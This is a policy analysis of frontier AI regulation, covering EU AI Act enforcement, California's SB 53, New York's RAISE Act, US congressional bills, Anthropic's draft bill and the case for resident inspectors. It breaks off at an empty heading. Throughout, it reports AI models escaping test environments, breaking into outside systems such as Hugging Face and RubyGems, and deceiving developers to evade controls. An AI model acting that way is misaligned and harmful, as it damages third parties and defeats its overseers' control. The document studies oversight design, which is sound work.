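A company that judges its own compliance can be lenient even when it is honest. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported several shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the model's best answers. It concluded that each lapse posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. The lapses do look minor, and few companies volunteer such a list. But Anthropic was judging breaches of its own rules, and it relaxed one of the rules it had broken.

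OpenAI's record is more worrying. Basu cites a New York Times report that its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If that is right, people with the relevant expertise had noticed a problem, but the company's internal arrangements did not make anyone act on it. An outside auditor with access to such warnings could have helped if someone other than those executives received its report. The accord's fourth layer is well designed for this because the auditor reports to independent directors.

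The evidence on competition is mixed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026. The pause is meant to last six weeks and give researchers time to develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

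Commercial pressure evidently leaves room for some caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on news of the decision, although the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in September that his company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

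But six weeks is short, and Anthropic chose both the length of the pause and the person who will judge when to end it. The pause is weak evidence of what a company would do if caution delayed it by a year while a rival took its customers. The best evidence for that harder case is what the companies have written. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reserved the right to do less if others do less, and they probably would.

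The lack of penalties matters most when a breach stays private. Without fines, the main sanction is damage to a company's reputation, which can happen only if the public learns of the breach. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Yet under the accord, as reported, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, with no stated duty to publish them. A bad audit would therefore hurt a company's reputation only if it were leaked or the company chose to release it.

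Companies could fix part of this without waiting for a law. They could publish a summary of each audit, including unsolved problems, and announce any loosening of a framework a month before it takes effect, so that employees, customers and outside experts have time to object. Neither step would stop a company determined to go ahead, and Amodei now wants legislation that would apply to his competitors as well.

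## Requiring safeguards through laws already in force

Laws that bind competitors equally already exist in the European Union, California and China, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of them requires a particular classifier or form of vetted access to prevent biological or cyber misuse. They differ in how much they demand beyond disclosure and in how likely a regulator is to notice a breach.

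### How the EU's rules fit together

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act places four extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article requires companies to follow a process and, more loosely, to achieve a result, but it lets them choose the safeguards.

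The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, details how companies can comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), while Meta declined because it thought the Code restricted innovation. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

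*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing gives a company an agreed format for making its case, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still reject that case. Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume a company is obeying the law, only to companies that meet a harmonised European standard. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says that companies following the Code also gain this presumption, but Article 55 does not provide for that.

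### One model, from notification to report

The table follows an imaginary model from a company that has signed the Code. The company learns on March 1, 2027 that the model's training will pass the Act's compute threshold, and it plans to release the model on June 14.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass the threshold | March 15 |
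| Confirm a safety framework that covers the model | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before release | April 12 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirming it | April 19 |
| Complete a full risk assessment and submit a Model Report | Before release | June 13 |
| Report a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on severity | Depends on the incident |
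| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if something undermines it | June 14, 2028 |

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model that no company has reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of the models it designates, so outsiders can see which ones the stricter duties cover.

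During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Code mentions data filtering, refusal training and staged access as examples of safeguards a company might choose.

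The Model Report describes the risks, the safeguards and the results of outside evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must also give enough independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with minimal safeguards, unless it makes an equally safe model available to them. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose responsibly. This promise would remove one obstacle to researchers reporting jailbreaks, at least for the evaluators a company accepts.

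The AI Office therefore learns a great deal about a company's reasoning before the model goes on sale, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to release it. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the Office has to object if it disagrees.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties applied without enforcement for the first year. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million.

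*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures. The European Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors did. With this access, the AI Office could repeat SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra without its classifiers, using requests the developer had never seen.

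In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the EU AI Act protects. Otherwise the process is slower. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under the Act's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), it can request specific measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern.

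Those evaluations need staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies by September 1. That is about one evaluator for each company. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, after considering any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. It also prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which take less work than a formal case but are not public.

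AI Frontiers doubts that the fines will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Deterrence depends as much on how often the Commission catches violations as on the size of the fine. Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover saves €200 million a year by skipping a safeguard, and has a one in four chance of being caught and paying the maximum fine of €600 million. Its expected fine is €150 million, so skipping the safeguard still saves money. If the chance of being caught rises to one in two, the expected fine is €300 million, which is more than the company saves. A recall could cost more than either expected fine.

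The Commission has several ways to find a breach besides its own tests. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for firms that build products on someone else's model. But the main source is still the developer's own reporting. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

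### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The Commission's first major case may concern the incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

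Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think it does not. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes two exclusions that support their view. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and another article excludes such models from the Act altogether. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale.

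The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Other parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", and companies must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which may be long before its release. These provisions would have much less effect if the duties began only when the model went on sale.

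The Commission's argument is therefore weaker for models that a company never sells than for those it has released or is preparing to release. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, so it could argue that the Act never applied to that model. The Commission could answer that OpenAI had other models on the market and had promised, by signing the Code, to manage risks throughout development. But the Code is a voluntary aid to complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope.

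If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which models run with the fewest safeguards. Under a broad reading, however, a company that could be fined whenever a test went wrong might test less. The Commission could avoid this by penalising inadequate isolation or a missing incident report rather than the dangerous behaviour that a test is meant to reveal.

Withdrawing a model also does little after an incident if the company has already replaced it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, perhaps by restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic imposed this restriction on its own internal evaluations in October. If the Commission ordered it, the main difference would be that Anthropic could not lift it alone.

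### What the AI Office can learn about biological risk

Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office may struggle to compare what providers send it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. They mostly test the standard public version of a model, and the Office has little insight into how providers respond to worrying findings before and after release.

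GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting biological incidents;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they resist attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

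The first would close an important gap, because tests of the public version reveal little about what a vetted scientist, or someone using a stolen account, could do with fewer classifiers blocking requests.

A standard format for reporting uplift would show the Office where companies' baselines differ, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, though it would not make companies choose the same baseline. Naming specific responses would make breaches easier to detect, because an inspector can check whether a company switched on a particular classifier but not whether it took "appropriate measures".

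Companies could adopt much of this voluntarily, but some of the recommendations would require the AI Office to issue guidance or revise the Code.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, relies more on publication. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before it could take effect, the governor and legislature agreed to remove the prohibition and replace most of the text with rules modelled on California's.

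| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
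| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act itself |

The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A new laboratory with billions from investors and almost no customers could train a model as capable as its rivals' and be subject only to California's lighter duties, which include issuing a basic report on each new model and reporting incidents.

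A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and protection of model weights. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it must explain the redactions.

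SB 53 therefore turns a company's promises into legal duties without specifying what the company must promise. A firm that commits to pausing a dangerous release can break the law by releasing it anyway, while one whose framework describes procedures it "may utilize", as xAI's did, has much less to violate. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, which California could counter by requiring more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make.

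SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's law does. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including risks from models that get around its oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the Office in writing. This duty applies even if the company has not put the model on the market.

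The rules on reporting incidents are much narrower. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A model that deceives its own developer to escape controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53. New York's shorter deadline would not help with an incident outside the definition.

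Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors recognise this weakness in general terms. They write that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and must decide how to sort the reports. They describe the approach behind SB 53 as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check what the companies claim. So far, verification is the less developed part. SB 53 contains nothing like the European Commission's right to inspect a model's weights, and the Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

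In California, an employee is therefore the most likely person to reveal a breach. The law protects staff whose work concerns critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Members of the public can report incidents to the state too. Outsiders can compare a company's framework with its model reports, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if a company skips an internal test and nobody reports it, the state is unlikely to find out.

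The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be 3%. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would attract publicity, which may worry a listed company more than the fine. New York's new office can write rules, so it may eventually require more than California does.

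The two states and the EU have similar enough requirements that one document can largely serve all of them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53. Illinois has a similar framework, according to the Carnegie report. The overlap makes compliance cheaper, but any weakness in the common approach, such as letting companies set their own thresholds, appears in every jurisdiction that copies it.

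### China

China's main rules cover services offered to the public. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exclude companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, which leaves a wider and less disputed gap for internal testing than the EU's rules do.

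The technical standard behind these assessments is unusually precise. A provider prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The standard therefore measures both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals, which many Western companies report in incompatible ways. But it mainly covers political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a model could pass while giving detailed help with a pathogen.

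China's regulators see part of a provider's evidence before the service opens. Afterwards they can question the service like any other user, so a visible failure, such as a forbidden answer, is fairly easy to detect. An agent that escapes a company's test environment would be much harder to notice. Regulators can order a provider that ignores a warning to suspend its service.

China's announcements on severe AI risks go further than its legal requirements. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. However, the framework is guidance and sets no capability thresholds that oblige developers to add safeguards. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but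 leaves companies' duties to later rules.

### Company discretion and rules that go out of date

Critics of the European and American laws object that developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers compares this with aviation, where the US regulator allows no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft manufacturers must meet that limit, but AI developers can set their own and also choose the tests that show whether they have met it.

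The usual reply is that nobody yet knows enough to set such a figure for AI. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, while AI developers have few incidents and models that change every few months. The Carnegie report says that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. AI Frontiers accepts that standard thresholds would be hard to set for every risk at present, but argues that regulators should work towards them.

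China's refusal test supports both sides. A fixed number leaves a company little room to argue, and an official with modest technical knowledge can check it. But a model that refuses 95% of plain questions might still fail against the first jailbreak attempt. The number also stays the same as attacks improve, unless someone revises the standard.

This is a strong argument against writing test scores or particular safeguards into a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving every decision to companies. A regulator can set the format of a report, set the deadline for reporting an incident, or establish a right to inspect a model without predicting which safeguards will work in two years. These rules go out of date slowly because they concern what the regulator gets to see.

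To keep its technical requirements current, the EU's Code calls for measures that are at least "state of the art". When one company develops a better classifier, the standard rises, and the others have to explain why they have not matched it. But the leading companies largely determine what the state of the art is, and their frameworks leave room for them to relax their safeguards in response to one another. If they all did so, the AI Office would need its own view of what a good safeguard can achieve, and its evaluation unit would have to be able to defend that view against companies with far more staff.

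## Proposals for binding standards, licences and inspectors

The European Commission can already keep a dangerous model off the market. Three proposals in Congress would give the US government a similar power. One would also make developers meet a government safety standard, and another would make them wait for approval before each release.

### The three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

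| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who decides what is safe enough | The government, through binding standards | The government, when it approves or refuses a model | Mostly the developer, as there are no binding federal safety standards |
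| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government blocks a release | The Commerce Secretary forbids it | It withholds approval | It uses its power against a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

If a busy or understaffed regulator did nothing about a new model, the model would stay off the market under MONITOR but could go on sale under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal for compulsory testing before release, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that assigned the testing to the Department of Energy and covered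 any developer that used more than a set amount of training compute.

SAFE goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before release and also before companies used them internally, a stage that European law may not cover. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

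A company that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability rule fits incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but fits biological misuse less well, because in those cases a person directs the model and intends the harm.

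SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Only about 14 months separated OpenAI's first "High" rating for biology from its first "Critical" rating for cyber.

FRONTIER has changed the most. It began in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Seven weeks later they introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including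 minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and a licensing system that covered the outside verifiers but not the models.

The July version also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, counting stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But the bill would have overridden state safeguards and given whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

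The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters had praised the July bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Preserving state laws may therefore lose votes, but it does not rule out Republican support, since Maloy backs SAFE partly because it lets Utah set its own safeguards.

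In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. SAFE comes close to meeting all three requests, although its evaluators would work for the government. The revised FRONTIER Act would not have the government set binding standards.

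None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE's sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, and Schiff announced MONITOR a day later, according to their releases on Targeted News Service. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill will still need either the signature of a president who prefers voluntary commitments or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

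### Anthropic's draft and the word "imminent"

Politico obtained a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic has also written in October 2026, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the bill, the government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

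Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

The two numbers are nearly the same as California's, but California uses them to decide which risks a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may act. The word "imminent" makes the draft's test much harder to meet. In the invented example used earlier to set a threshold, an unprotected model adds $400 million of expected harm a year, yet no attack is imminent on any given day, so the government could prove every figure and still lose in court. The trigger suits an agent that has already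 escaped or an attack that investigators have discovered in preparation, but it is poorly suited to biological risk that builds up slowly.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, partly because it would prevent other federal departments from suspending models under the framework. Tech Times UK cautions that this does not prove the government would lose every other legal power. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. California's law relies heavily on disclosure and incident reports.

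There is a case for requiring strict conditions and a court hearing before the government can suspend a model. Such a hearing would have forced officials to present their evidence before they took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. But a court could instead review the decision after the suspension, which would protect the company without leaving the public exposed during the legal proceedings.

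Anthropic told Politico that its draft AI safety bill contained "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after criticism of the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the text.

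### Two plans in the Senate

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws and that the senators disagreed about who should test the models. They had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

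Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-point framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under it, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for advanced models, including open-source ones. The government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Models with dangerous abilities would face closer review. Developers would have to report incidents, including any in which a model unsafely improved itself or other models without human instruction.

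An aide suggested that officials with national security expertise would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division is sensible because the first kind of test may need classified knowledge, while the second mostly needs good engineers. The framework leaves out enforcement, which the aide said could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, so this outline could matter more than some finished bills.

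### Microsoft's compulsory tests and customer checks

Microsoft also wants the law to require government testing before release, but only for frontier models. Companies would still test their own models and qualified outsiders would assess them, with more scrutiny as the risk grew. Governments would set standards for safety and robustness. Microsoft argues that officials are especially useful in testing frontier models because officials hold sensitive data and the models may have abilities nobody has seen before.

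Microsoft proposes that legislation set out in advance a range of measures governments could take when a model fails a test, rather than an automatic ban. Governments would start by asking for more information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, and could go as far as restricting a developer's computing power or placing a capability under stronger public control. Having these options would make officials more likely to act, because they will often do nothing if their only alternative is a ban.

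The second proposal extends "know your customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering, to AI. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power, or that give customers elevated access to risky capabilities, would have to find out who the customer is, who ultimately controls them, and whether later activity points to misuse or a stolen account. Ordinary identity checks can miss who is in control, because a shell company can have a real director with a valid passport and still be working for someone else.

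Microsoft wants countries to agree on common triggers for closer checks. Without them, a customer trying to avoid attention could rent a tenth of the computers they needed from each of ten providers and stay below every provider's limit.

These checks would catch people who build large models more reliably than people who misuse existing ones. Undoing an open-weight model's safety training can cost less than $200, and no provider will investigate a bill that small. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the checks, because it rents out computing power and can afford a compliance department that smaller competitors cannot. Even so, checks at computing providers are among the few measures that could reach a developer who ignores every other rule.

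### Evaluators who stay in the building

An outside tester usually sees a nearly finished model for only a few weeks, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator working inside the company could see earlier versions, internal use and the warnings that staff send to their managers. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for making independent monitors inside AI companies compulsory, and described them as one of the most promising suggestions. GovAI worked on embedded assessors the same month, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes resident examiners and a hazard scale.

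The delays after the Hugging Face break-in and the false police tip are a good argument for resident evaluators. An evaluator might not have noticed either event before the company did, but could have reported it to the government the day the company found out. An evaluator on site could also ask why executives had dismissed a safety warning.

Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff can start to see problems as the company sees them, and some will hope for a job there. Rotating inspectors every year or two, paying them from public funds and making them wait before joining a company they have inspected would all help. The drawback of rotation is that a new inspector may need months to learn how a company's systems work.

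### One model under four kinds of law

The proposals combine four basic legal designs, which are easier to compare using one example. Suppose a company has trained a model that can give a beginner significant help with a known biological weapon. Under the invented requirement used earlier, its safeguards must prevent a biology graduate with a week to spare from getting detailed answers to more than one in ten forbidden questions. Shortly before the planned launch, outside testers get answers to three in ten.

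| Legal design | What the company must do before release | What happens after the failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Publish its threshold, its safeguards and a summary of its tests | It may release the model if it reports the result honestly and its own framework does not forbid the release |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm | It decides for itself, but releasing the model unrepaired would be strong evidence against it in court |
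| Government standard | Show that its safeguards meet the official limit of one in ten | It must repair the safeguards and test again, and an earlier release breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt |
| Licence | Submit the model and the evidence, then wait for approval | The regulator refuses, or approves the model with conditions, such as vetted users only |

The disclosure rule is cheap and gives outsiders information they can criticise. In this case, it would stop the release only if the company had promised not to release a model in this condition, so the rule is less effective against companies that make fewer or weaker promises.

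The duty of care is the only one of the four that does not require anyone to have foreseen the danger. A company could breach it by ignoring a risk that appears in no standard, such as a faulty update that misleads a hundred lenders at once. But courts usually rule after the harm has happened. The victims of a biological attack would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model and that better safeguards would have made a difference, and the attacker may have left no records. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns. A company that can lose at most $5 billion has no financial reason to take more care to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $5 billion one. The power to block a release, which the Senate negotiators proposed, would partly fix this.

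A government standard sets requirements for safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and it applies equally to careful and careless companies. But a company can train its safeguards to pass a test it can predict, so the regulator would have to keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly.

Licensing gives the regulator the most control because the regulator can weigh everything about a model, including things no standard mentions. It also gives the government great power over a company that depends on one product. An administration could delay a licence for a firm that had criticised it, or for a rival of a firm it favoured, and justify the delay as caution. A licensing law therefore needs published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal, all of which matter less for a disclosure rule.

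### Nuclear plants, laboratories and banks

Supporters of licences often cite nuclear power. An American plant cannot operate without a licence, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at every operating site. The comparison holds for the size of a possible accident and the value of on-site inspectors, but not for how quickly the technology changes. A plant's first licence can run for 40 years, whereas OpenAI supplied new versions of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days before it went on sale.

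Nuclear plant operators can make many changes without prior approval if they document why the change does not raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. An AI law could likewise let developers fix spelling mistakes in a model's answers without permission, but require a new review before they loosen a biological classifier or add access to laboratory equipment.

Biosafety levels are the closest existing model for a hazard scale. Laboratories work at one of four levels, with stricter containment required for more dangerous microbes and procedures. With a similar scale for AI, a company could see at once which safeguards its model needs, and regulators could compare models without reading hundreds of pages. Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels.

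Its experience also shows the difficulty of using a single rating, since dangerous abilities in different domains did not arrive together. A model may deserve the highest level for cyber and a low one for biology, so a scale needs a separate rating for each domain. Microbiologists also know how dangerous a familiar virus is from the people it has infected, whereas a model's rating rests on tests that may underestimate its abilities. Those abilities can grow after release when someone connects the model to better tools.

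Bank supervision is in some ways the best model for inspecting AI companies. Examiners work permanently with the largest banks, see confidential records and can order changes without closing the business. Banks also change constantly, as AI companies do. However, the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Besides access, evaluators inside an AI company would therefore need a rule that sends any unresolved finding, within a fixed number of days, to someone with the power to stop a release.

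### Too few inspectors, and tests that do not exist yet

The European Commission has a few dozen people to evaluate models, and any American regulator would compete for specialists with companies that can pay far more. The June draft behind FRONTIER proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). That would pay for substantial oversight because so few companies train the most advanced models. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $30 million a year, assuming $500,000 per evaluator including equipment. The harder task would be finding sixty people who understand the inner workings of AI models and also know virology or hacking.

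MONITOR and FRONTIER reduce the government's need for staff by relying on outside verifiers. Those verifiers still have to recruit specialists, and the regulator has to know enough to notice when a verifier is too lenient. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose customers, even under a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft that bars fees that depend on the result. A regulator could instead choose each company's verifier and pay it from a levy on the industry.

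More inspectors would help less where no reliable test exists. There is no agreed test for whether a model can replace a rare weapons expert, so a regulator licensing such a model would have to rely on judgement. That is a good reason to begin with what testers can already measure, such as whether safeguards withstand the known types of attack that FAR.AI used.

### Delay

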